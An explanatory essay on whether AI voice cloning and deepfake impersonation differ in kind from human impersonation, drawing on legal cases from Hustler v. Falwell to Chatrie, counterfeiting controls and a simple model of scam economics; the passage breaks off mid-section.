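# Is Impersonation by AI a Different Kind of Harm from Impersonation by People?

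## What would make machine impersonation different in kind?

Impersonation means presenting words, a voice or a likeness as those of a particular real person or office-holder, whether or not the impersonator wants anyone to believe it. Comedians and telephone swindlers both do it. Since the late 2010s, people have also used artificial intelligence (AI) to do it. Programs that learn from recordings can now copy a voice from a few seconds of speech, or put one person's face on another's body in a video. People with no skill at mimicry can use these programs to make a joke, an election advertisement or a fraudulent call.

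Few people doubt that AI impersonation can do harm, but they disagree about whether the harm is new. A new harm might call for new rules, while the existing law of fraud, defamation and privacy may need little more than enforcement if the harm is the same one human mimics have always done. Both sides use "different in kind" loosely and often mean different things by it.

### Impersonation, parody, forgery and lying

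An impersonation is deceptive when its maker intends the audience to believe that the real person is speaking or acting. The film *Forrest Gump* (1994) impersonated President Lyndon Johnson by showing him awarding a Medal of Honor to a fictional soldier, but it deceived nobody about him. Pretending to be "an officer from the tax authority" on the phone is also impersonation, even if the caller claims an office rather than a name. A chatbot that passes for an unspecified human is a separate matter, because no particular person has lost control of their words or face.

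Parody imitates a person to comment on them or on something else, and it works only if the audience recognises the imitation. So a parody can be an impersonation without being deceptive. But someone can later use it to deceive people in a way its maker never intended, for example by cutting a satirical clip out of its programme and reposting it as news.

Lying and forgery are harder to distinguish, and the law professor Blitz (2020), in *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods*, does so with variations on a real case. Xavier Alvarez falsely said that he had won the Medal of Honor, and in 2012 the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected his lie. This was only a lie because Alvarez spoke in his own name, and his listeners could judge whether to trust him. Blitz then imagines Alvarez building a fake official register of medal winners with his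 own name on it, or making a video of President Reagan hanging the medal round his neck. In both cases, the audience would believe they were checking Alvarez's claim rather than relying on his word.

Blitz identifies two lies in a forgery, the false information and the false claim that it comes from a normally reliable source. Deceptive impersonation always includes the lie about the source, but the information itself may be true. If Alvarez had really won the medal, a fabricated video of the ceremony would still have attributed words to Reagan that he never said. A forgery also need not impersonate anyone, as when somebody doctors a navigation chart.

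### How programs copy a voice or a face

A voice clone is synthetic speech that copies a particular person's voice from a recorded sample. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual process. One neural network, the speaker encoder, turns the sample into a list of numbers (an "embedding") that captures what distinguishes this voice from others. Another network, the acoustic model, has been trained on many people's speech to map text to sound. From the embedding and a typed script, it predicts the acoustic features of the script spoken in that voice, often as a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A vocoder then turns these features into audible sound. The impersonator supplies only the script and a few seconds of clean recording. Older systems stitched sentences together from a large stock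 of one speaker's recordings, so every new voice needed its own database. Cloning still works less well with noisy samples and with accents that are rare in the training data, and embeddings capture emotion and rhythm poorly. A related technique, voice conversion, avoids some of these problems by having a person speak the lines and then changing the timbre to match the target's.

The classic face swap similarly separates who a person is from what they are doing. An encoder learns to reduce pictures of two people to a code for pose, expression and lighting, and a separate decoder for each person learns to rebuild that person's face from the code. The program then runs a frame of the first person through the encoder and the second person's decoder, which produces the second face with the first one's expression, and blends the result into the original frame. This method needs hundreds or thousands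 of images of each face. Newer programs need only a single photograph of the person whose face is being inserted and the video it will go into. People call the products deepfakes, meaning images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. US bills and statutes tend to use the term "digital replica" for a realistic computer-generated copy of a person's voice or likeness.

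### Four interests that impersonation can injure

The most familiar victim is the audience, who may lose money or make a choice they would not otherwise have made. In 2019, fraudsters cloned a chief executive's voice and tricked a British energy company, a subsidiary of his firm, into transferring $243,000. During the 2024 US primaries, voters received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Sun and colleagues cite both as typical misuses.

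People have an interest in controlling their own identity, and impersonation can harm that interest even when it doesn't harm the audience. Suppose a company clones an actor's voice for an advertisement without her permission and labels the voice as a clone. No listener is harmed, but the actor didn't get to decide what her voice is used to sell. In many US states she can sue under the right of publicity, which gives people control over the use, mainly commercial, of their name, voice or likeness.

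The person impersonated also has an interest in dignity. This is separate from control over their likeness, which even a respectful replica can take away without degrading anyone. Degrading replicas can also hurt people who never used their likeness commercially. Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case, since they humiliate the person even though viewers may know the footage is fake. The law does not always provide a remedy for humiliation. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused a well-known preacher damages for a crude magazine parody.

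The last interest is the ability to rely on recordings, which the whole public shares, including people who never encountered the imitation. Blitz borrows the philosopher Regina Rini's term "epistemic backstop" for a source that people turn to when testimony conflicts or looks doubtful. Police body camera footage is one example, and a phone call to a colleague whose e-mail looks odd is another. But a voice clone can now answer that call. A guilty person may also benefit from calling a genuine recording fake, an advantage that scholars call the liar's dividend.

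One act can harm several of these interests at once. The Biden calls bore on voters' choices, Biden's control of his own voice and, to a small degree, everyone's trust in a familiar voice on the phone. The interests are still worth separating, because a technology may increase the harm to one without affecting the others.

### What "different in kind" can mean

Machine impersonation would be different in kind, in the strongest sense, if it were a **new wrong**, meaning that it injured an interest that human impersonation never injured. There are few candidates for such an interest. Arguably, people have an interest in there being no file that strangers can use to generate speech in their voice. An impressionist can't injure that interest, because her imitation exists only while she performs it. It is debatable whether this interest is separate from the interest in controlling one's identity.

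A weaker sense is **aggregate harm**, in which each act is a familiar wrong but many together cause a harm that none causes alone. If one prankster imitates a mayor and announces a flood, some people are inconvenienced and the prankster is fined. If residents receive such calls every week, they may stay at home when the real mayor tells them to leave, a harm that no single prankster caused.

A **remedy gap** arises when existing rules no longer cover or deter an old wrong. Suppose a statute forbids the unauthorised use of a person's "photograph or recorded voice" in advertising. Read literally, it would not cover an advertiser who synthesises the voice from scratch, though the injury is the one the legislature had in mind. A gap can also arise even when the law's wording covers the wrong. Fraud is a crime whatever voice the fraudster uses, but the threat of prison does little to deter a caller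 in another country who can try again at almost no cost.

These senses matter because they point to different responses. A new wrong needs a new prohibition. An aggregate harm may call for limits on volume or on the supply of tools. A remedy gap may need only an amended definition, a higher penalty or more investigators.

The test for a difference in kind is to compare two impersonations alike in victim, message and effect, one done by a person and one by a machine. Suppose a gifted mimic had made the call to the energy company and obtained the same $243,000. If the two calls seem equally wrong, and for the same reasons, then the machine added nothing to the wrong itself, and any difference must lie in how often such calls happen or how well the law handles them. If a difference remains when everything else is equal, it is a candidate for a new kind of wrong. By this test, the wrong Blitz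 describes is an old one. He thinks deceptive deepfakes often deserve less protection than spoken lies because they pass off one person's say-so as independent evidence, which a forged government register also does.

Experiments rarely match everything. Sun and colleagues report a study of political speeches in which people found deepfakes harder to recognise when software had synthesised the voice than when a voice actor had performed it. The message and medium were nearly matched, but the study bears on realism and does not show what anyone lost as a result.

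Because the test compares pairs of acts with equal effects, it misses any harm that comes from the number of impersonations. Finding an aggregate harm requires comparing all the impersonations people would commit without the technology with all those they commit with it. Finding a remedy gap requires checking whether the same rule covers both acts and whether the culprit is about as likely to be caught.

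### The argument and where it could fail

The case for treating machine impersonation differently has three premises.

1. AI imitation differs from human imitation in scale, cost, realism or detectability.
2. That difference changes the harm.
3. A changed harm calls for a different rule.

The claim that machine impersonation is different can be tested by measurement, and it holds if any one of the four differences is real, so a sceptic has to disprove all four. Evidence that voice clones fool no more people than good mimics do would rule out a difference in realism but not one in cost. The rest of the argument can then rely only on the differences that remain, and arguments often go wrong at this step. Somebody shows that cloning is cheap, then describes an injury that depends on the copy being perfect, although a cheap, unconvincing imitation does different damage from a rare, flawless one.

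A difference between machine and human impersonation does not make the harm different if the harm depends on something else. Imitating a voice may never have been the hard part of fraud. Finding a victim who can move money, and getting the money out before the bank notices, may be as hard as before, in which case easier voice imitation would change the method but not total losses. The harm may also stay the same if people adapt quickly, for instance by calling back on a known number before they pay. Only data on what people lose or come to believe can settle this, because data on how good the technology is do not measure harm.

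The step advocates most often leave undefended is the one from a changed harm to a different rule. It fails if the old rule already covers the changed harm, if the harm calls only for more enforcement of that rule, or if the proposed rule would do more damage than it prevents, for example by silencing satirists while anonymous fraudsters ignore it. A different rule also need not be about AI. Lawmakers can write a technology-specific rule, which depends on the method used ("computer-generated"), or a harm-based rule, which depends on the injury or the intent, whatever the method. Showing that the law should change does not establish which kind of rule to choose.

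### When cheapness changed the law: *Carpenter v. United States*

It can be hard to see why a difference of degree should justify a different rule. If something is lawful when done once, slowly and at some expense, it may seem no worse when done quickly and for free. American courts have faced this question over police surveillance, and the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) reviews how they answered it.

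The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and for most searches the police need a warrant. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that following a car along public roads was not a search, even when officers put a beeper in the car to help them keep up with it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. But it warned that more sweeping tracking might call for different principles. The Court considered such tracking in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had ordered a wireless carrier, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records showing which cell sites Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search and that police need a warrant for such records (McCubbin 2018, *Summary*).

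Much of the reasoning concerned cost. The Court observed that before the digital age, following a suspect for long was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". Nobody had needed a rule against tailing everyone all the time, because no police force could afford to do it. Phone records removed that obstacle. Officers could reconstruct anyone's past movements with the click of a button, without having decided beforehand whom to follow. The Court treated the two methods differently, even though a week of tailing by detectives and a week of phone records might yield much the same list of streets and look nearly alike in a matched comparison.

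A convincing false video of a president once took a film studio, as Blitz notes about *Forrest Gump*. That expense protected the public from impersonation much as the price of a surveillance team protected it from tracking. But *Carpenter* rested on more than low cost. A phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and the Court called location data "qualitatively different" from the bank records and dialled numbers that police could already obtain without a warrant. The ruling also restrained the government, whereas a rule against imitations restrains speakers, whom the US Constitution protects. So the case shows that lower cost can change how the law treats an act, but not that it should do so for impersonation.

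*Chatrie* complicates this. In this case police had two hours of location data from Google, and the government argued that so short a period revealed too little to count as a search. The Supreme Court refused to set any minimum. The majority reasoned that officers were choosing their two hours from a database that held everything, so the small selection did little to reduce the power the database gave them. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) recounts Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which argued that the period was short, the search centred on a public place and the user had opted in. Applied to impersonation, the majority's approach would let legislators restrict a single clone because of concern about millions, even if that clone did no more harm than a comedian's impression. Legislators who want to go that far have to explain why the single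 case should bear the burden, and the aggregate harm alone does not explain it.

### The objection that courts can adjust the old rule

*Carpenter* can also be read more conservatively, as creating no new rule. O'Rourke's *SCOTUS Issues Landmark Decision on Cell Phone Location Information* describes it as a narrow decision that adapted the traditional test of whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr calls this pattern "equilibrium adjustment". He argues that when a new tool expands or shrinks police power, judges change the level of protection to restore the earlier balance. They ruled against the police when officers pointed thermal imagers at a house, and for the police when officers looked down from an aeroplane at marijuana that a grower had hidden behind high fences. If judges can do the same for impersonation, legislatures may not need special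 statutes about AI.

Blitz adopts this approach for deepfakes. Free-speech law has long allowed people to lie in their own words but let the government punish those who falsify official records. Video used to belong with the records because hardly anyone could fake it. Now that many people can, Blitz argues that courts should still treat it like a record, and should not give a deceptive fake the protection of a spoken lie merely because video has become easy to make. He acknowledges that once everybody knows video is easy to fake, relying on it may no longer be reasonable, which would leave no trust for the law to protect. He answers that courts should not stop protecting that trust so easily, just as they did not expect householders to retreat to the cellar to avoid thermal imagers.

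The objection is strong, but a judge who adjusts a rule because a technology upset the balance has already accepted that the technology changed the harm. The remaining dispute is whether that change needs a new rule or a new reading of an old one, which depends partly on how legislators drafted the old one. Courts can adapt a word like "unreasonable" to new cases, but they have much less room with a closed list of protected items, such as photographs and recorded voices.

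The law also adjusts slowly. *Carpenter* left open whether police could take less than seven days of records without a warrant, and the Court did not answer that question for two hours of Google's data until *Chatrie*, eight years later. Google had already moved this data from its own servers to users' phones in July 2025, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer the kind of warrant under review.

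## How did the law treat impressionists and forgers before AI?

Courts ruled on human impersonators for more than a century before voice cloning existed, and those rulings provide the human side of the matched comparison. Judges rarely treated impersonation as a single wrong, and they applied different rules to satirists, advertisers and forgers. A performer could imitate a singer in a nightclub without owing anything, while an advertiser who used the same imitation in a radio commercial could owe millions of dollars in damages.

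### Satire that nobody believes

In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement for the Italian liqueur Campari. The real advertisements were interviews with celebrities about their "first time", meaning their first taste of Campari. *Hustler* used the name and picture of Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, and invented an interview in which he recalled drunken incest with his mother in an outhouse. It included a small-print note at the bottom that the advertisement was not to be taken seriously.

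Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the page to describe real events, but it awarded him $100,000 for emotional distress, plus punitive damages. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). It held that a public figure can recover for the distress a caricature causes only if the caricature contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

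Falwell had argued that the magazine meant to hurt him and that the page was outrageous. Chief Justice William Rehnquist answered that political cartoonists usually mean to hurt. Thomas Nast, for example, drew New York's "Boss" Tweed for years in what one historian called a sustained attack. Rehnquist thought *Hustler*'s page was inferior to Nast's work, but he doubted that any principled standard could separate them. A test of outrageousness, he wrote, would let jurors punish whatever offended their tastes.

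So the ruling depended on what readers believed, and the malice and the pain were not enough for liability. It gives much less protection to a fake that readers take for real, such as an invented interview, because the person who made it up knows it is false. A federal judge drew on the same tradition of political satire in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), when he blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes.

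### Lies about medals and lies about office

Xavier Alvarez lied about winning a medal but did not pose as a particular person, so he was not an impersonator. His case matters here because it limited when an American government can punish a lie. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to claim a military decoration falsely. Justice Kennedy (2012), in *United States v. Alvarez*, wrote for four of the six justices who struck the act down. The government had argued that false statements deserve no constitutional protection. Kennedy replied that the bans courts had upheld, such as those on fraud and defamation, all involved some further harm, whereas this one targeted "falsity and nothing more". The act applied to a whisper at home as well as to a speech, even if the liar gained nothing.

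Kennedy therefore applied a version of strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a speech law. It requires the government to have a compelling aim and to use the least restrictive means. The government had no evidence that false claims lowered the public's opinion of medals. Critics had ridiculed Alvarez online once his lie came out, and a public database of medal winners could expose others like him without any prosecutions.

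Justice Stephen Breyer, whose concurrence supplied the other two votes, applied a less strict test. He noted that laws against lying nearly always require proof of harm or apply only where harm is likely. Trademark law, his closest comparison, typically requires proof that customers are likely to be confused. The three dissenters thought such lies were worthless and the act was too narrow to deter true speech. In 2013 Congress passed a new law that covers only people who lie about their service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to Hudson's encyclopedia entry on *United States v. Alvarez*.

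The bans that Kennedy left alone included those on falsely claiming to speak as a government official. Federal law has long punished this, but a false claim alone is not enough. In *United States v. Barnow* (1915) the Supreme Court required "some act in keeping with the pretense", although the office the impostor claimed did not have to exist. A federal appeals court upheld the modern statute two years after *Alvarez*. Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Tomsha-Miguel* (2014) explains that the judges treated the law as a restriction on conduct with an expressive element because the defendant had gone beyond bravado and acted in her assumed character. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Tomsha-Miguel* (2014) states that prosecutors did not have to prove intent to defraud, because the statute protects the integrity and good repute of government service. This interest resembles the public's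 interest in reliable recordings, since people need to be able to trust claims of office without checking each one.

### Imitations that readers took for real

Between 2006 and 2009 Raphael Golb, a lawyer, ran an internet campaign against scholars who disagreed with his father, a University of Chicago professor, about the Dead Sea Scrolls. He wrote some of it under invented names. He also sent e-mails in the scholars' own names, including some in which a New York University professor appeared to admit to plagiarism. Golb said in his defence that he had been writing satire.

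New York's highest court rejected that defence in *People v Golb* (2014), an opinion by Judge Abdus-Salaam. It upheld 19 counts of criminal impersonation and forgery by six votes to one. Fox News' *Top New York court upholds misdemeanor convictions for online impersonator* reported the court's conclusion that many of the e-mails went beyond a prank meant to cause passing embarrassment. The impersonation statute requires an intent to gain a benefit or to injure or defraud somebody, and the judges held that "injury" includes injury to reputation, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Aggravated Harassment Statute Unconstitutionally Vague and Overbroad*. New York Appellate Digest's *Criminal Impersonation* (2013) reports that a lower court had already found that free speech did not protect Golb, because prosecutors had charged him for making it look as if his victims had written the e-mails,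 whatever the e-mails said.

The same judges threw out much of the rest of the case. They struck down the harassment statute as vague and overbroad. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Dead Sea Scrolls Impersonation Case Convictions Partially Affirmed* (2014), the charge of unauthorised computer use failed because the legislature had aimed that law at hackers, and the identity theft charge failed because an e-mail sent in a professor's name does not falsify his university's business records. Prosecutors had tried to apply old statutes to a new medium, and the court allowed this only where the wording already covered the conduct.

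Golb intended to mislead his readers about who was writing, but an English newspaper lost a case even though it had named the real writer. In 1997 the London *Evening Standard* began running a spoof diary under the name and photograph of Alan Clark, a Conservative politician famous for his real diaries. A line beneath the heading said that the journalist Peter Bradshaw was imagining Clark's entries. Clark sued for false attribution of authorship and for passing off, the English wrong of misrepresenting one's goods as another's and so damaging that person's goodwill. In *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998), Mr Justice Lightman found that a substantial number of readers had taken the column for Clark's own work. The paper could go on parodying him, but it had to make the authorship clear.

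Bradshaw's disclaimer failed even though it was more prominent than *Hustler*'s. *Hustler*'s hardly mattered, because readers would doubt even without the small print that a minister would boast of incest to a liqueur company. But a vain, indiscreet diary by Alan Clark was entirely plausible, so readers who skipped the introduction had no reason to suspect a joke. A parodist who relies on a label therefore takes a greater legal risk when the imitation is closer.

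American courts are more forgiving of confusion. In 2016 Anthony Novak made a Facebook page that copied the look of the Parma, Ohio, police department's page. It advertised free abortions in a police van and a recruitment drive that discouraged minority applicants. When the department posted a warning about the fake page, Novak reposted the warning there and deleted comments that revealed the page was a joke. Police arrested him under an Ohio law against using a computer to disrupt police work. He spent four days in jail before a jury acquitted him. He then sued the officers.

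In an early ruling in Novak's case, in 2019, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit wrote that the test for parody is what a reasonable reader would think, even if a few people are confused. But in *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022) the court held that the officers were immune from the suit, because they could reasonably have thought that copying the warning and deleting the comments were not protected parody, and no earlier case had clearly established otherwise. The ruling therefore does little to settle whether Novak's page was lawful, but it does show that a parodist becomes vulnerable when he starts removing clues that his work is a parody.

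### Sound-alikes in advertisements

Courts examined skilled vocal mimicry most closely in cases about advertising. In 1985 the agency Young & Rubicam made nineteen television commercials for Ford, using hit songs of the 1970s. It tried to hire the original singers and used sound-alikes for the ten songs whose singers it could not get. When Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down, it hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. The agency played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Friends told Hedwig they had thought the singer in the commercial was Midler. The agency had a licence for the song and did not use Midler's name or picture.

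Most of the law Midler tried did not help her. Copyright does not protect a voice, and Congress had expressly allowed performers to imitate one another's recordings. A California statute gave damages for the use of a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness", but the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, and the judges read "likeness" to mean a visual image. Judge Noonan (1988), in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, found a remedy in California's common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. He held that an advertiser commits a wrong if it deliberately imitates the distinctive and widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product. He declined to say that every vocal imitation in an advertisement is unlawful. Nancy Sinatra had lost a similar case in 1970 because she was claiming rights in a song, "These Boots Are Made For Walkin'", whose owner had licensed it,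 whereas Midler claimed only her voice.

A jury later awarded Bette Midler $400,000, according to the University of Oregon's *Right to Publicity*. The Los Angeles Times' *Speaker Must Be a Voice, Not an Echo* suggested that the impressionist Rich Little would probably dislike the ruling. Musicians soon tried to extend the ruling to instruments. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Carlos Santana sued Miller Beer over an imitation of his guitar playing and settled out of court.

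Tom Waits's case followed within months of Midler's, and its record shows in detail what the advertisers knew. Waits, known for his gravelly voice, refused on principle to make commercials and had said so in interviews. An agency working for Frito-Lay, a snack company, modelled a radio advertisement for corn chips on his song "Step Right Up", a parody of sales patter. It auditioned Stephen Carter, a Dallas musician who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits. The musical director warned Carter that he probably sounded too much like Waits to get the job. The agency also recorded a safer version with another singer, told Frito-Lay about the legal risk and promised to cover any damages. Frito-Lay chose Carter's version, which more than 250 stations broadcast.

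The trial judge told jurors to find for Waits only if people who knew his voice believed he was singing, and were not merely reminded of him. The jurors found for him, and Judge Boochever (1992), in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc*, upheld their award of $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages, though he cancelled a further $100,000 as a duplicate. The compensation included $100,000 for what Waits could have charged and $75,000 for harm to his goodwill and future earning power. The largest part, $200,000, was for injury to his peace and feelings. He had been humiliated by seeming a hypocrite, and had spent days on the phone telling friends that the singer was not him. A claim built to protect a celebrity's commercial value thus also compensated him for an affront to his dignity.

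The same appeals court went further that year, in a case that involved no such deception. Samsung had advertised video recorders with a picture of a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, turning letters on a game-show set, with a caption about the longest-running game show of 2012. The ad clearly referred to Vanna White, the hostess of *Wheel of Fortune*, and the defendants themselves called it the "Vanna White" ad. Judge Goodwin (1992), in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, agreed that a robot was not her "likeness" under the statute, but held that the common law protected her whole identity, however an advertiser evoked it. He argued that a rule listing nine forbidden methods would only encourage advertisers to find a tenth.

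Judge Arthur Alarcón dissented from that part. He argued that the imitations in the earlier cases had led people to think the celebrity was really involved, but nobody could mistake a metal robot for Vanna White. He also pointed out that California's legislature had added voice and signature to its statute in 1984, but not identity. Judge Kozinski (1993), joined by two colleagues, objected in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* when the full court refused to rehear the case. He wrote that no one would think of White without the game board, and that a monkey in a wig beside the board would evoke her just as well. He thought the decision gave celebrities a right to stop people from reminding the public of them, with no exception for parody. Goodwin had described the difference between a parody and a commercial knock-off as "the difference between fun and profit". Kozinski answered that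 *Saturday Night Live* also makes jokes for money.

White won $403,000 from a jury in 1994. Kozinski's objection still has force, because when liability doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the imitation, only its commercial purpose distinguishes unlawfully evoking someone from making an ordinary joke.

### What makes a forgery

Under England's Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, a person commits forgery by making a false instrument with the intent that somebody will use it to make another person accept it as genuine and, because of that, act to their own or someone else's prejudice. The document must be false about its origin, such as who made it, when, or on whose authority, but its contents may be true. The crime is complete once the forger has made the document with that intent, even if nobody is deceived.

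Parliament defined "instrument" to include discs, tapes and soundtracks that store information. On its face, this definition would cover a fabricated recording of a director ordering a payment, whether a mimic or a program produced the voice.

New York's forgery law is wider on intent, covering anyone who falsely makes a written instrument to "defraud, deceive or injure another". Read literally, it might cover someone who signs a letter with a pseudonym just to stay anonymous. The Second Circuit narrowed the law when Golb took his case to the federal courts. Prosecutors must show an intent to cheat, defraud or deprive someone by deception, and some of Golb's convictions were overturned because his e-mails did not show that intent, according to Patterson Belknap's *Of Dead Sea Scrolls and Criminal Impersonation*. The crime therefore protects people who act on false documents, and deceiving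 them about who wrote a document is only part of it.

### Did the method ever decide a case?

Some of these cases contain their own matched comparisons. Stephen Carter sang like Tom Waits in his band for ten years without a lawsuit, but advertisers had to pay more than $2 million after using his imitation to sell corn chips. The purpose had changed, and listeners now believed they were hearing Waits. Golb wrote under both invented names and his victims' names, and the impersonation charges rested on his use of the victims' names. Falwell and Waits both suffered distress, but only Waits's audience believed the imitation was real.

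The results depended mostly on four things: whether the audience believed the imitation, what the imitator intended, whether he was selling something, and whether anyone was hurt. No one factor decides every case. The claim in *White* did not require proof that anyone had been fooled, and the claim in *Clark* did not require that the author meant to deceive. Under *Alvarez*, even a deliberate lie can go unpunished if the government cannot connect it to an injury.

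The technique mattered much less. The defendants used print, e-mail, a trained human voice and a costumed machine, and Goodwin wrote that it was irrelevant how an advertiser took someone's identity, only whether it did. Even Alarcón's objection to White's claim over the robot depended on the audience, because he thought nobody would believe the robot was White.

But method did matter under California's statute. An advertiser would have owed Midler damages under it for using a recording of her voice, but not for hiring Hedwig to produce nearly the same sound. The statute therefore left a gap for human mimicry decades before voice cloning. Judges filled it from the common law, but a state whose courts recognise no such claim would have needed new legislation. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 explicitly covers simulations of a voice as well as the voice itself.

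### Banknotes and colour copiers

Currency law restricts copying itself, sometimes even when the copyist does not intend to cheat anyone. The same English act of 1981 makes it an offence to reproduce a British banknote on any material and at any scale without the issuer's written consent. The Bank of England prosecuted J. S. G. Boggs under this rule. Boggs was an artist who drew banknotes by hand and openly offered the drawings in exchange for goods. A London jury acquitted him in 1987.

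American law once banned nearly all pictures of the country's money, then allowed some in black and white if they were much larger or smaller than real notes. *Sports Illustrated* tested these limits with a colour cover of hundred-dollar bills pouring into a basketball hoop. In *Regan v. Time, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that such pictures serve an educational, newsworthy or similar purpose, because officials would have had to judge their content. It upheld the limits on size and colour, which restricted how people could copy money, whatever the picture's message, and applied even to publishers nobody suspected of fraud.

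Colour copiers, and then scanners and inkjet printers, let people counterfeit money without the process camera, printing plates, press and skill with inks they had once needed. According to the Treasury, digital equipment produced less than 1 per cent of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and about 40 per cent by 2002. These percentages show how people made fakes, not how many they made. Counterfeits remained rare. In 2006 the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service estimated that about one US note in 10,000 was counterfeit.

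Part of the reason is that authorities and manufacturers responded. The Treasury added a security thread and tiny printing to notes from 1990, then a watermark and colour-shifting ink from 1996, none of which a copier could reproduce well. Copier makers added circuits that detect banknotes and block copying. Many currencies carry a pattern of small rings that these copiers can detect. Some colour laser printers also print faint yellow dots that encode the machine's serial number and the time of printing, which lets investigators trace a page. By 2004 Adobe's Photoshop, an image-editing program, blocked users from opening scans of some notes.

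In 1992 Congress relaxed the flat restriction on publishers by letting the Treasury permit colour illustrations of currency. The Treasury then allowed one-sided pictures well above or below real size, provided that publishers destroyed the plates and files afterwards. In 2001 Congress extended the counterfeiting laws to digital and electronic images of US currency, but only for people who intend to defraud.

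Banknotes were easy to protect with such controls because a government issues only a few designs, a small number of companies make the copiers, and hardly anyone has an honest need for a full-size, two-sided copy of a twenty-dollar bill. A program that blocked imitations of any real person's voice would have to recognise millions of voices, and it would also stop the satirists whom *Falwell* protects.

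### The camera and the right of publicity

The right that Midler, Waits and White relied on grew partly out of an earlier panic about a machine that copied people, the portable camera. The law professor Goodyear tells the story in *Dignity and Deepfakes*. Photography was slow, bulky and mostly done by professional portraitists until George Eastman began selling the portable Kodak in 1888. Strangers could then photograph people in the street without asking. In 1890 the *Hawaiian Gazette* warned of the "Kodak fiend", who caught people in awkward poses for friends and enemies to laugh at. In England a group of men formed an association to thrash photographers who took pictures of women coming out of the sea.

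That same year, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, a future Supreme Court justice, published an article in the *Harvard Law Review* proposing a right to privacy. They worried that cameras and cheap, sensational newspapers could together put a private moment before a mass audience. They also noted that someone who sat for a portrait might have a contract claim against a photographer who misused it, but a passer-by who was photographed had no contract to enforce.

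A flour company printed the face of a young woman, Abigail Roberson, on 25,000 advertisements without her consent. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled that she had no claim and that any remedy was up to the legislature. The decision caused such anger that the state passed a statute the next year requiring written consent to use a person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade. Georgia's highest court recognised a similar right without a statute in 1905, and by 1940 fourteen states had such a right. A federal court used the name "right of publicity" in 1953.

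Goodyear sees a close parallel with deepfakes, since in both periods a new way of reproducing a person's likeness arrived alongside a new way of spreading it. He argues that courts should restore the right's original concern with dignity, which faded as the right became a form of commercial property, and apply it to platforms that refuse to remove deepfakes after a complaint. He accepts that a camera, unlike a deepfake, records something that happened, but thinks the worry about losing control of one's likeness is the same.

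The parallel is looser on one point, because most of the plaintiffs who made the law were people whose faces had appeared in advertisements, as Roberson's had in lithographs, rather than victims of Kodak fiends. The camera made the public anxious about likenesses, but commercial misuse produced the lawsuits, and New York's legislature wrote its 1903 act around that misuse. The act did not mention cameras and applied equally to photographs, engravings and paintings, so it did not become obsolete when the technology changed. But it covered only what it listed, and the legislature did not add the word "voice" until 1995.

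## Does cheaper imitation change fraud?

Colour copiers and inkjet printers made banknotes easy to copy, but counterfeit notes stayed rare. AI has made people easy to imitate, and the effect on fraud could be just as small or much larger, depending on what was holding fraudsters back. AI voices should lead to more theft if fraudsters lacked convincing voices, but may only lead to more phone calls if they lacked bank accounts that could receive stolen money.

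### What a scam call earns

Suppose a gang phones people, pretends to be a relative in trouble and asks for money. Its profit is

profit = N × (p × v × (1 − m) − c)

where N is the number of people the gang calls, p is the chance that any one of them pays, v is the amount a victim pays, m is the share that launderers keep for moving the money, and c is the cost of each call. The part in the outer brackets is the average profit on one call.

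In an invented example, each victim pays $500 and the launderers keep 40 per cent, leaving the gang $300. If one person in a hundred pays, the average call brings in $3. A call that uses $10 of a human caller's time therefore loses $7, while an automated call that costs $0.30 makes $2.70.

The gang breaks even when p equals c ÷ (v × (1 − m)), which is 3.3 per cent with human callers and 0.1 per cent with automated calls. Some people are much more likely to pay than others, and a gang that can roughly tell them apart will have its human callers phone only people with a chance above 3.3 per cent. With automated calls, it is worth phoning anyone above 0.1 per cent. The gang had no reason to phone the people in between before, because calling them cost more than it brought in.

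An automated call can be profitable even if it is less convincing than a human caller. If only three people in a thousand believed it, it would still make $0.60. So a fall in cost can create new victims regardless of how realistic clones sound in listening tests.

Cost matters far less when each theft is large. If the gang poses as a chief executive, asks for $5 million and keeps $3 million of it, it could spend $30,000 on each target and break even if one in a hundred paid. Saving a few hundred dollars on a mimic would hardly affect its plans. AI could still help such a gang by raising p, or by letting people who are not good mimics try the fraud. But the argument from cheapness applies mainly to small thefts from many people.

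### Why scammers told absurd stories

The model treats c as a fixed price per target, but much of the cost of a scam comes after the victim has responded. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used this in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012) to explain a feature of e-mails promising a share of a hidden fortune. They kept mentioning Nigeria long after the country had become known for this kind of scam, even though a more plausible story would have drawn more replies.

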